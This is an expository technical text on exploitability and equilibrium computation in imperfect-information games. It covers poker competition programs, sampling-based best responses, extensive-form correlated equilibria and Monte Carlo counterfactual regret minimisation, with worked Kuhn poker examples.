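Poker researchers measure exploitability in milliblinds per game. A milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A program that always folds loses 750 milliblinds per game, because it alternates between posting the big blind and posting the small blind, which is half as large. One that always raises can lose 3,698. As a rule of thumb, a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

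With help from the programmers, Johanson and colleagues evaluated seven entries from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

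Rockhopper was the top-ranked program, yet a best response would win more than twice as much from it as from either version of Hyperborean. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only nine milliblinds per game but was almost three times as exploitable as the best entry. PULPO played a pure strategy designed to beat weak opponents, and it won the competition's event for the highest total winnings. Head-to-head results were therefore a poor guide to a program's worst-case losses. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent is unlikely to inflict those losses in practice without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance.

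Even Polaris, the University of Alberta program that narrowly beat professionals in 2008, consisted of strategies exploitable for between 227 and 264 milliblinds. In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson (2016) calls it "shockingly exploitable by human standards".

### Strategies solved in a simplified game

Most of these programs relied on abstraction. Their designers sorted similar hands into groups called buckets, solved the smaller game in which players know only their bucket, and used the solution in real hold'em. Earlier work on toy poker games had found that a finer grouping sometimes produced a more exploitable strategy. Johanson and colleagues tested four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em. With all four, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies, though with diminishing returns.

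Solving the abstract game more accurately, however, could make the strategy worse in the real game. As counterfactual regret minimisation ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the real game it fell at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a program improves on its training data and gets worse on new cases. The abstract solution is safe against opponents who see only buckets, but a real opponent can see their own exact cards.

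They also found that training on slightly wrong payoffs could make a strategy less exploitable. In one abstraction, the ordinary solution was exploitable for 267 milliblinds, while a strategy trained with a 4% bonus for winning was exploitable for 261. They suggest that the changed payoffs may mask some of the errors from abstraction.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, removed the overfitting by simplifying the game for only one player. Their method, CFR-BR, trains a player who sees buckets against an opponent who sees every card and plays best responses in almost all of the game. In one abstraction, exploitability under ordinary training fell to 241 milliblinds per game and then rose to 289, while CFR-BR reached 61. In the much larger abstraction behind the 2011 version of Hyperborean, CFR-BR reduced exploitability from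 104 to 41. Even a strategy small enough to fit on a 1.44-megabyte floppy disk had an exploitability of 176, lower than most of the 2010 programs. The less exploitable strategies still lost in direct play. The strategy with an exploitability of 61 lost by 17 to 19 milliblinds per game to the ordinary strategy from the same abstraction.

Algorithms for solving games also came to use the public tree. They include the decomposition method of Burch and colleagues and CFR+, which essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015 after a three-month computation.

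### A library for five games with hidden information

Few researchers outside poker had tools for computing exact best responses in large games, and many papers on learning algorithms measured exploitability only in games with a few thousand states. In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, an open library that computes exploitability exactly for five larger games, and used it to compare learning algorithms.

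In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a claim about all four dice until a player challenges it. The other games are 3 × 3 versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another in the "phantom" and "dark" versions, but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

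| Game | Game states | Information sets | Value to player 1 | Seconds per best-response calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 |

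The times are for a 24-core server with 256 gigabytes of memory. Rudolph and colleagues give a general range of 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. The standard routine in OpenSpiel ran out of memory on all five games. It did finish on Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, but took 527 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for exp-a-spiel.

The library stores strategies in sequence form, which it makes roughly a thousand times more compact than the game trees. The payoff matrix A would still be a problem, because it can have an entry for every leaf. At eight bytes each, ten billion entries would take up 80 gigabytes. But player 1's best response to a strategy y requires only the vector g = Ay, which has one number for each of player 1's sequences. A leaf reached by the sequences s and t contributes a single term to it:

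g(s) ← g(s) + A(s, t) · y(t).

The library therefore plays through the game, computes each entry when needed, adds the product to g and discards the entry. A backward pass over player 1's information sets then finds the best response. The same procedure gives player 2's best response, and the exploitability is half the sum of the two values.

This saves memory, but the program must still go through billions of positions. In the board games, it divides the work by the first two moves. Separate threads process the 9 × 9 = 81 possible openings in parallel, adding their results in 18 buffers so that they do not overwrite one another. Walking the public tree would help little in these games, because an outside observer sees almost none of the moves. It does help in Liar's Dice, where every claim is public and all the dice are rolled at the start.

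The value of 1 for dark Hex means that player 1 can always win. Rudolph and colleagues found a pure strategy that always wins and checked it against an opponent who picks every move at random. Such an opponent could make any possible sequence of moves, so a strategy with no chance of losing to it cannot lose to anyone.

The library also includes solvers that produce near-equilibrium strategies for comparison. After 512 iterations, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation produced strategies with an exploitability of about 0.0004 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.001 in abrupt dark Hex.

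### Exact benchmarks in 2026

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) uses Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games to test a new way of training neural networks. Standard methods judge a move partly by what happens after it in sampled games, which adds noise that never disappears because equilibrium strategies keep randomising. Fan and Farina instead average over the possible later actions. In all three games, their method had more than 15% lower exploitability than every tuned alternative and used about 5% more computation. They count 52.4 million information sets in Liar's Dice, over three times as many as Rudolph and colleagues do for the same number of dice and faces, so published game sizes are not always comparable.

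A game can also be made much longer without its exploitability becoming harder to compute. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) replaces each decision in Kuhn poker and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel with a walk across a grid. The square the player ends on determines the action, and a player who reaches no action square in time forfeits. The opponent does not see the walk, so one can calculate the probability of each action and evaluate the resulting strategy in the original, shorter game.

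With walks of 20 steps, ordinary self-play in Goofspiel learned nothing useful, while training that started from recorded mid-game positions kept improving. But in a game designed to test the risks of this approach, always starting from recorded positions gave players false beliefs about hidden moves, and exact evaluation showed that exploitability stayed above 0.7. Mixing in games from the real start, and giving the network an input that identified the type of start, largely fixed the problem.

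Li, Schultz and colleagues had language models write and improve search programs in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), then computed the programs' exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker (a small two-round game) and Liar's Dice. In Leduc poker, the new search rules were less exploitable with 100 simulated games per decision than a standard method was with 1,000. But adding a program that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from their actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21. Li and colleagues explain that a worst-case opponent can act deceptively to make such guesses wrong.

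The best responses in these tests are exact against the strategy being evaluated. *NashDreamer* trains a network inside a learned model of the game, and that model may contain errors. For evaluation, it queries the network at every information set of the true game and computes best responses in that game, using exp-a-spiel for phantom tic-tac-toe.

### Where exact computation stops

No-limit hold'em is far too large for this exact computation. By Johanson's 2013 count, the largest competition version has about 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ game states, roughly 10¹⁴⁷ times as many as limit hold'em. The 2011 shortcuts combine private hands and equivalent suits, but they don't reduce the number of public betting sequences. Letting players choose bet sizes multiplies the branches of the public tree, and the algorithm must visit all of them.

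Exact results for no-limit hold'em therefore cover only small parts of the game. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) computes exploitability in two endgames that begin on the river and allow two bet sizes. The figures do not include what an opponent could gain by betting other amounts or exploiting mistakes earlier in the hand.

For the full game, Fan and Farina report an average win of 33 ± 19 milliblinds per hand over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. However, a strategy can do well against particular opponents and still have a large weakness, as Rockhopper's results show. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) instead uses a simplified best response designed for poker, and *NashPG* (2025) trains a new opponent against the finished strategy when a game is too large for exact calculation. Both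 methods can give only a lower bound on a strategy's exploitability, because a stronger opponent might win more.

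## Best responses against a sample of strategies and chance moves

No-limit hold'em has too many histories to search for an exact best response, but a computer can still solve a random part of such a game exactly. Dudík and Gordon (2009), in *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games*, draw a complete pure strategy for every player except the responder and a complete list of outcomes for chance. They call this combination a scenario. The responder can still take any action. The draws remove every branch that chance or the other players did not pick, and the usual backward pass solves the rest.

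Drawing complete strategies in advance relies on the easier half of Kuhn's theorem, by which a player who is not absentminded can make all random choices before play begins. Dudík and Gordon impose the same condition on chance, so that no chance event may occur twice on one path, and they assume that the players have perfect recall.

### A sampled tree in Kuhn poker

Suppose player 2 follows the equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker, which bets a Jack after a check one time in three and calls a bet with a Queen one time in three. Player 1 does not know these probabilities and has only three plans drawn from the strategy:

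| Sampled plan | Jack after a check | Queen facing a bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bet | fold |
| 2 | bet | call |
| 3 | check | fold |

All three plans do the same thing with the other cards and situations. There are only six deals, so we can use all of them instead of a sample. This gives 18 pairs of a deal and a plan, each with weight 1/18.

Under plan 1, when player 1 has the Queen and player 2 has the Jack, player 2 folds if player 1 bets. If player 1 checks, player 2 bets and player 1 can call or fold. Only these three endings remain, and they form the best-response tree for this pair of deal and plan. The best-response tree for the whole sample is the union of the trees for all 18 pairs.

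At E, where player 1 has checked a Queen and faces a bet, player 2 holds the Jack in two pairs and the King in three. Calling earns 2 · 2 + 3 · (−2) = −2 in total and folding earns −5, so player 1 should call. At the opening decision, checking a Queen earns −2 + 1 = −1, where the 1 comes from the showdown against plan 3's Jack. Betting earns 3 · 1 + 3 · (−2) = −3. Player 1's best totals with the Jack and the King are −6 and 8. The best response to the sample earns (−6 − 1 + 8)/18 = 1/18 of a chip per hand.

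As in the full tree, perfect recall lets player 1 settle the decision at E before the opening decision. All five pairs at E follow the same earlier action, a check with a Queen, and removing branches cannot change this.

The value of 1/18 is too high, since no reply to an equilibrium strategy can earn player 1 more than −1/18. Player 2 bluffs twice as often in the three plans as in the equilibrium strategy.

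### Two measures of size

Kuhn poker is so small that sampling saves almost nothing. Dudík and Gordon's main test was Indian poker, in which each of three players holds a card against their forehead and sees only the other two players' cards. Everyone antes one dollar, then the players take turns passing or betting one more dollar. Once somebody bets, each of the others has one chance to match the bet.

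With eight cards, a player may see any of 56 ordered pairs of cards. For each pair, the player has four possible decisions with two actions each, depending on what the others have done. That makes 448 sequences per player and 1,344 in all, a total that Dudík and Gordon call the sequence complexity, Γ. (They leave out the empty sequence.)

Once a deal and the other players' strategies are fixed, at most three endings remain. Player 1 can bet at once, or pass and then, if the opponent bets, match the bet or pass again. The best-response complexity, Λ, is the size of the largest tree that can remain for a single strategy profile and scenario. It grows with the number of actions a player may take in a row, whereas Γ also grows with everything the player might observe. A player who sees one of a million signals and then guesses heads or tails has two million sequences, but only one decision in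 each sampled tree. With M sampled profiles and M′ sampled scenarios, the combined tree has at most about Λ · M · M′ nodes.

### How many samples are enough

Consider one fixed reply whose payoffs always lie between −r and r. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average over M independent draws is far from its true expected payoff:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−Mε² / 2r²).

A best response is not fixed in advance, because the algorithm picks it after seeing the sample. The estimates must therefore be accurate for every reply at once. If there are N pure strategies, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the N separate chances. This step is the union bound. The total stays below δ if

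M ≥ (2r²/ε²) · ln(2N/δ).

N can be enormous, but the formula contains only its logarithm. N is the product of the numbers of actions at the player's information sets. Since any number A is smaller than 2ᴬ, N is less than 2 to the power of the player's number of sequences. The logarithm of N, and therefore the sample size, grows at most linearly with the number of sequences.

In Kuhn poker, N = 64 and r = 2. The bound requires about 6,300 draws to keep the error below 0.1 chips with 95% probability. A game with twice as many two-action information sets would have 4,096 strategies, 64 times as many, but would need only about 9,600 draws. Reducing the error increases the number of draws more, since halving ε quadruples M.

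The same sample can be used to evaluate many strategies because it fixes only the other players' strategies and the chance moves, leaving the responding player's choices open. Each draw determines the payoff of every possible reply, so replies don't have to be simulated separately.

### Equilibria with a moderator

Dudík and Gordon use best responses as one step in a search for correlated equilibria of multiplayer games whose payoffs need not sum to zero. Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A moderator draws a strategy profile from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player which strategy to play, much as a traffic light directs drivers at a crossing. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey.

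In an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a game tree, the moderator gives each player a complete plan before play. Forges and von Stengel (2002), in *Computationally efficient coordination in game trees*, proposed the extensive-form correlated equilibrium. The moderator still draws complete plans, but reveals each recommended action only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. A player who disobeys receives no further recommendations.

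The job-market game, which Dudík and Gordon adapt from that report, shows why the timing matters. A student decides whether to study and then answers "yes" or "no" to an interview question. The employer hears the answer and decides whether to hire, without knowing whether the student studied. The employer wants to hire only students who studied. Studying slightly lowers the student's payoff, and being hired raises it by more.

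The moderator can choose the right answer at random, tell the employer to hire only if the student gives that answer, and recommend it to the student at the interview. A student who has not studied gets no recommendation and has to guess. If the student instead receives the complete plan at the start, it includes the answer, so studying is pointless. In every ordinary correlated equilibrium of this game, the student therefore never studies and the employer never hires.

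To test for an equilibrium, one has to consider every way of disobeying. Dudík and Gordon describe each by a trigger, which is an information set and a recommended action there, and a strategy to follow afterwards. The player obeys until the trigger occurs and then switches to that strategy for the rest of the game. For a trigger deviation φ of player n and a strategy profile s, the regret is

r_φ(s) = uₙ(s with φ applied to n's plan) − uₙ(s).

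A distribution is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium if the average regret of every trigger deviation is at most zero, and an ε-approximate one if it is at most ε. A player who responds to several triggers could gain more than ε, but at most ε times that player's number of sequences. Dudík and Gordon set ε small enough in their experiments to allow for this.

They also chose this equilibrium because it is easier to compute. Forges and von Stengel showed that ordinary correlated equilibria lead to NP-hard problems even in two-player games without chance moves, whereas an extensive-form correlated equilibrium of such a game can be found in polynomial time. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) describes all the extensive-form correlated equilibria of these games with a polynomial number of constraints. Later researchers found a polynomial-time method for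 games with any number of players and chance moves. Celli, Farina and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, say that this method cannot scale beyond toy problems in practice. They give a learning method in which each player reduces the regret for each trigger separately, and prove that the empirical frequency of play converges to the set of extensive-form correlated equilibria.

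Nobody yet knows whether an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a game tree can be found in polynomial time. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, proved that finding one is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and equally hard if the moderator may mix only a limited number of strategy profiles. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, proved that players who learn such an equilibrium by minimising regret may need exponentially many rounds to reach high accuracy.

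### Reweighting the strategy profiles

A game may have many extensive-form correlated equilibria. Dudík and Gordon look for the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread distribution, and can add a bonus for the payoffs of chosen players. The solution is a limit of distributions of the form

q(s) ∝ exp(w · u(s) − Σ λ_φ r_φ(s)),

where w holds the bonus weights and the sum runs over all trigger deviations. Each λ_φ is a penalty on profiles against which φ would pay. The penalties start at zero, so without a bonus every profile is equally likely at first.

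In each round, the algorithm finds the deviation with the highest average regret R and raises its penalty by

(1/2r) · ln((r + R)/(r − R)),

where r now bounds the size of any regret. Suppose r = 1 and a deviation gains 1 against three quarters of the profiles and loses 1 against the rest, so that R = 1/2. The penalty rises by ½ ln 3. The first group's weight falls from 3/4 to 0.433 and the second group's rises from 1/4 to 0.433. The two groups now balance and the deviation no longer pays, though others may.

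The update is the same as in AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that repeatedly shifts weight towards the training examples it still gets wrong. AdaBoost's guarantee also applies, so without a bonus the average regret falls below ε within 2r² ln|S|/ε² rounds, where |S| is the number of strategy profiles. Since ln|S| is below Γ, the number of rounds needed grows at most linearly with the sequence complexity. Each round changes only one penalty.

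Finding the worst deviation requires a sample of profiles from q and a slightly larger tree. Along each sampled course of play, the player may leave at any recommended action and enter a best-response tree from there. One backward pass over this deviation tree finds the best strategy after every trigger. The sample-size bound is the same as before, with N now the number of trigger deviations. Eight-card Indian poker has up to 10⁷⁰ of them, but about 33,000 profiles would be enough to estimate every regret to within a tenth of r with 95% probability. With sampled scenarios, the regret estimates must be accurate for all deviations and all strategy profiles at once, so N is the number of deviations times the number of profiles. Its logarithm is still at most proportional to Γ.

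The remaining step is to draw profiles from q. Calculating their probabilities directly is infeasible because it requires summing the weights of more than 10¹⁶⁸ profiles. But the ratio of two profiles' weights is easy to compute, and Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling needs only these ratios. It starts from one profile and repeatedly picks an information set, redraws the action there according to the relative weights, and decides whether to accept the change. Over a long run, profiles appear with approximately their probabilities under q. Dudík and Gordon save memory by storing only the actions that matter to the current scenarios and deviations, and drawing the others at random when needed.

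The complete algorithm provably returns an ε-approximate equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes independent samples, which a Markov chain supplies only approximately. The implementation also departed from the prescribed sample sizes, starting with 100 profiles and adding one every ten rounds. It reused each sample for several rounds with adjusted weights and took larger steps when these helped, with limits to avoid fitting the current sample too closely. Reusing samples and intermediate results made the program several orders of magnitude faster.

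### The job market, Indian poker and the grid

In the job-market game, the algorithm reached an exact equilibrium in fewer than 15 rounds in every run. In ten runs without a bonus, the student studied and got the job between 26% and 36% of the time. The student's payoff ranged from 2.1 to 2.7 and the employer's from 0.1 to 0.5. In ten more runs with a bonus for the sum of the payoffs, the student always studied and the employer always hired, for payoffs of 4 and 5 respectively. These runs differed only in how often the right answer was "yes" or "no".

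Indian poker is far too large for any method that lists strategies, because each player has at least 10⁵³ of them even after merging those that never differ in play. Dudík and Gordon ran the algorithm until the regret had fallen to about a ten-thousandth of its initial value. Their theory predicts that ten times as many rounds will cut the regret by a factor of about three, but after the first thousand rounds the factor was closer to 30. Player 1 lost money on average to the other two, who act later and so know more. Adding a large bonus to one player's payoff moved the result roughly in that player's favour.

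The grid games have many more players. Each player occupies one cell of an L × L grid, chooses one of three actions and plays a separate random game with each neighbour. An earlier exact method needs tables with 3ᴸ entries, and its reported results go only up to 6 × 6. Dudík and Gordon solved grids up to 20 × 20, with 400 players and a sequence complexity of 1,200, stopping when regret had fallen to a thousandth of its starting level. Running time grew slightly faster than Γ², and memory use grew more slowly than Γ².

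These experiments sampled strategies but not chance moves. The job-market and grid games have no chance moves, and Indian poker has so few deals that the program used all 336. Players in the grid games act only once, without seeing what anyone else does, so their results show that the method can handle many players but not that it can handle deep trees.

### Why the best reply looks too good

A best response to a sample almost always appears to earn more than it really does. Suppose a player sees one of 1,000 signals and then guesses the result of a fair coin, which has nothing to do with the signal. Every strategy is right half the time, so the best response is worth 0.5. Now let the player choose the best guess for each signal in hindsight, using two sampled tosses per signal. Half the time the two tosses agree and the best guess is right both times. Otherwise it is right once. The average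 score is

½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75.

With 100 tosses per signal, the average is still about 0.54. The excess over 0.5 is roughly 0.4/√n for n tosses at each information set, so it depends on the number of samples per information set. Two thousand tosses would give a score of about 0.51 if there were a single signal, but 0.75 if they were spread over 1,000 signals.

The sample-size bound accounts for this. With 1,000 signals there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, and the bound gives about 139,000 tosses, or 139 per signal, for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability. With that many tosses, the actual excess is about 0.034.

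In Kuhn poker, the three sampled plans made player 1 appear to win 1/18 of a chip per hand. The sampled value can be too high but not too low, because any three plans, played equally often, form a strategy for player 2, and player 1 can earn at least −1/18 against every strategy. Samples with too few bluffs therefore don't cancel the error from samples with too many. Over all possible samples of three plans, the sampled value averages about +0.067, while the true value is −1/18, or about −0.056.

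In general, each fixed strategy has an unbiased score on the sample, but the algorithm picks the strategy with the highest score, and a high score is partly luck. To correct the estimate, one keeps the chosen strategy and plays it against newly drawn strategies and chance outcomes. The new coin tosses do not depend on the guesses, so the average score is 0.5 whichever guesses the player chose. Player 1's best response to the three plans likewise averages −1/18 against fresh plans from player 2's equilibrium strategy. On average, the two scores enclose the true best-response value:

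score on fresh samples ≤ best-response value ≤ score on the original sample.

Fresh samples correct only the estimate of the strategy's value. The strategy may still be worse than a true best response, and using the new sample to choose among several candidates biases their scores in the same way.

Dudík and Gordon's algorithm mostly avoids the problem because it returns the last sample of profiles as the moderator's distribution, so regret is measured on the same distribution that the players face. Sampling scenarios would still cause an error, since the game can produce scenarios outside the sample.

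### Reusable trajectories and PEGASUS

The idea of testing every strategy on the same sample came from planning problems with a single decision-maker who cannot see the full state of the world. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, start from the obvious method of simulating each strategy separately. This requires a number of simulations proportional to the number of strategies, because runs of one strategy are of little use for evaluating another, which may soon choose different actions.

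Their solution is the trajectory tree. From the starting state, a simulator produces one random outcome for each possible action, then one for each action after that, and so on. Every deterministic strategy follows a single path through the tree, which plays the same role as a best-response tree for one sampled scenario. Hoeffding-type and union bounds again give a required number of trees, m, proportional to the logarithm of the number of strategies. If all estimates are accurate to within ε, the strategy with the highest estimate is within 2ε of the best available, because its estimate may be too high by ε and the best strategy's too low by ε.

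Kearns and colleagues extend the result to infinite classes of strategies. They replace the logarithm with the VC dimension, which, for two actions, is the largest number of situations in which the class can produce every combination of actions. The required number of trees does not depend on how many states the world has. However, each tree is large, with about 2ᴴ nodes for two actions and H steps. A program can reduce the work by building only the branches that the strategies under consideration reach.

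*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) replaces the trajectory tree with a list of random numbers. It assumes a simulator that takes its random numbers as input. A scenario consists of a starting state and one number for each step, fixed in advance and reused for every strategy. For example, if a move fails with probability 1/3, it fails whenever the number for that step is at most 1/3. Over H steps, a scenario needs H numbers, while a trajectory tree needs about 2ᴴ nodes. Dudík and Gordon suggest a similar method for games with too many chance events to list.

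Reusing random numbers does not remove the upward bias, as an extreme example by Ng and Jordan shows. A player chooses among infinitely many actions, each of which wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability. Each action has its own set of intervals, with total length 1/2, and loses when the random number falls in that set. Every such set with rational endpoints belongs to some action. For any finite sample, however large, some action's set contains none of the sampled numbers. That action wins every time on the sample and appears to be worth 1, although all actions are worth 0. A simpler simulator, in which every action loses when the number is at most 1/2, would remove the problem.

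In their largest experiment, Ng and Jordan trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away, using only 30 scenarios. They repeated the training ten times and tested each trained program on 50 rides. All ten had a median riding distance between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometres, compared with about 7 kilometres for an earlier method that took very indirect routes.

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) reduces the bias during the search. Its planner puts all the sampled scenarios into one tree and maximises the average score minus a penalty λ for each decision in the plan. Where there are too few samples to justify a separate decision, the planner uses a simple default. Suppose the default in the coin example with two tosses per signal is to guess heads. Switching to tails for a signal with two sampled tails raises the average score by only 0.001, so the planner keeps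 the default for any λ above that. The penalty can also make the planner miss a real advantage that appears in only a few samples.

Ye and colleagues contrast this with hindsight optimisation, which finds the best plan for each scenario separately and averages the results. This is like having one sample per information set, so the player always guesses the coin correctly and scores 1. Even with unlimited scenarios, the method gives only an upper bound on what a player can earn, because each plan relies on knowing how the chance moves will turn out.

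## Monte Carlo regret minimisation and robust counter-strategies

A best response computed from one sample overfits that sample. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, adjusts the strategy gradually, using a running total of regret for each action at each information set. Its sampled versions draw new chance moves and actions in every iteration, so sampling errors tend to cancel over time.

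### Regret at each information set

In each iteration, CFR evaluates the players' current strategies against each other. At every information set I, it compares the available actions by their counterfactual value. For player i, the counterfactual value of I is

vᵢ(σ, I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · π(h, z) · uᵢ(z),

where the sum covers every leaf z that play can reach through I, h is the history in I on the way to z, and π(h, z) is the probability that play continues from h to z. The regret r(I, a) is the amount by which this value would rise if the player always chose action a at I and kept the rest of the strategy. CFR adds up the regrets over all iterations, and regret matching then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

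Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start by choosing every action with probability 1/2. Player 2 has the Queen and faces a bet, so player 1 holds the Jack or the King, and each history has weight 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12. Calling wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, so its value is 0. Folding is worth −1/6, and the current strategy is worth −1/12. The regrets are therefore +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so player 2 always calls here in the second iteration.

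A player's overall regret is what the best single strategy would have earned over all iterations, minus what the player actually earned. It depends on the regrets at the information sets. For any alternative strategy σᵢ*, the gain in one iteration is

uᵢ(σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) = Σ πᵢ*(I) · σᵢ*(I, a) · r(I, a),

summed over player i's information sets and actions. Here πᵢ*(I) is the probability that σᵢ* contributes to reaching I. This step needs perfect recall, because one can put a single factor πᵢ*(I) in front of a whole information set only if all its histories share it. Since πᵢ*(I) is at most 1, the overall regret cannot exceed the sum, over all information sets, of the largest positive total at each. Without perfect recall this argument breaks down. Lanctot (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling and Regret Minimization for Equilibrium Computation and Decision-Making*, gives a zero-sum game with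 a forgetful player in which CFR fails to minimise average regret.

Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009), prove that the average regret after T iterations is at most

Δ · M · √A / √T,

where Δ is the range of payoffs and A is the largest number of actions at any of the player's information sets. To find M, group the player's information sets by the actions the player has already taken, and add up the square roots of the group sizes. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three sets before acting and three after a check, so M = 2√3, or about 3.5. Player 2 has six sets and never acts before any of them, so M = √6, or about 2.4.

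If both players' average regrets are small, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the two average regrets add up to the sum of the best-response values against the average strategies. The average strategy at I is

σ̄ᵢ(I, a) = Σ πᵢᵗ(I) σᵗ(I, a) / Σ πᵢᵗ(I), summed over the iterations t.

This is the conversion formula from Kuhn's theorem, applied to a player who picks one of the T strategies at random before the game.

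### The importance weight

Full CFR walks through the whole tree in every iteration. Lanctot and his co-authors proposed Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR), which visits only a random part of it. Let q(z) be the probability that an iteration visits the leaf z. MCCFR divides the contribution of each leaf it visits by q(z):

ṽᵢ(σ, I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · π(h, z) · uᵢ(z) / q(z), summed over the visited leaves below I.

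The factor 1/q(z) is the importance weight. A leaf z that contributes x to the exact value contributes x/q(z) to the estimate with probability q(z) and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is x. Summing over the leaves gives E[ṽᵢ] = vᵢ, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every relevant leaf has a positive probability of being sampled.

Versions of MCCFR differ in which moves they sample. The last column below gives the factor that still multiplies the payoff at a leaf after cancelling common terms:

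| Version | Samples | Tries every action of | Factor on the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance sampling | chance moves | both players | π_opponent(z) · πᵢ(h, z) |
| External sampling | chance and opponent's moves | player i | πᵢ(h, z) |
| Outcome sampling | all moves | nobody | πᵢ(h, z) / πᵢ′(z) |

The last row applies when chance and the opponent move with their usual probabilities, while player i follows a separate sampling strategy. The probability of player i's moves under that strategy is πᵢ′(z). Only the factor in this row can exceed 1.

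Each sample in external sampling, like each of Dudík and Gordon's scenarios, consists of one pure strategy for the opponent and one list of chance outcomes. The program draws these choices only as it needs them. In games such as phantom tic-tac-toe, it can reach the same opponent information set along several histories, so it has to store the sampled action and reuse it. If the players make about equally many decisions, an iteration visits roughly the square root of the number of histories.

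Lanctot and colleagues timed one iteration in four games, including latent tic-tac-toe, where each move is revealed one turn late, and Princess and Monster, a chase in the dark.

| Game | Full CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker, 500 cards | 28 s | 0.099 ms | 0.046 ms |
| Goofspiel, 7 cards | 110 s | 150 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 38 s | 70 ms | 0.062 ms |
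| Princess and Monster | 120 s | 28 ms | 0.085 ms |

The sampled versions need more iterations than full CFR, so the methods should be compared by the total number of nodes they visit. In Goofspiel, both external and outcome sampling brought the sum of the best-response values below 0.5 after a few million nodes, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat full CFR in all four games, though only narrowly in latent tic-tac-toe, where outcome sampling did worse than full CFR. For a fixed game, the regret bounds of all these methods shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, so sampling reduces the work by a constant factor.

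### One hand of outcome sampling

Ponsen and colleagues work through the first iteration of outcome sampling in Kuhn poker. They use "pass" for a check or fold and "bet" for a bet or call. Every action starts with probability 1/2. In the sampled hand, player 1 gets the King and bets, and player 2 gets the Queen and passes. The probability of sampling this leaf is q(z) = 1/6 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/24.

Let w = uᵢ(z) · π₋ᵢ(h) / q(z). The sampled action a has regret w · (π(ha, z) − π(h, z)), where ha is the history after a, and the other action has regret −w · π(h, z).

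| | Player 2: Queen, facing a bet | Player 1: King, opening |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff uᵢ(z) | −1 | +1 |
| π₋ᵢ(h) | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| w | −2 | 4 |
| π(h, z) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| π(ha, z) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Regret for passing | −2 · (1 − 1/2) = −1 | −4 · 1/4 = −1 |
| Regret for betting | 2 · 1/2 = +1 | 4 · (1/2 − 1/4) = +1 |

Regret matching now makes both players bet with certainty at these information sets. For player 2 this means calling, even though a call would have lost 2 chips to the King instead of 1. The call was never sampled, so outcome sampling gave it a value of zero, which is better than losing a chip.

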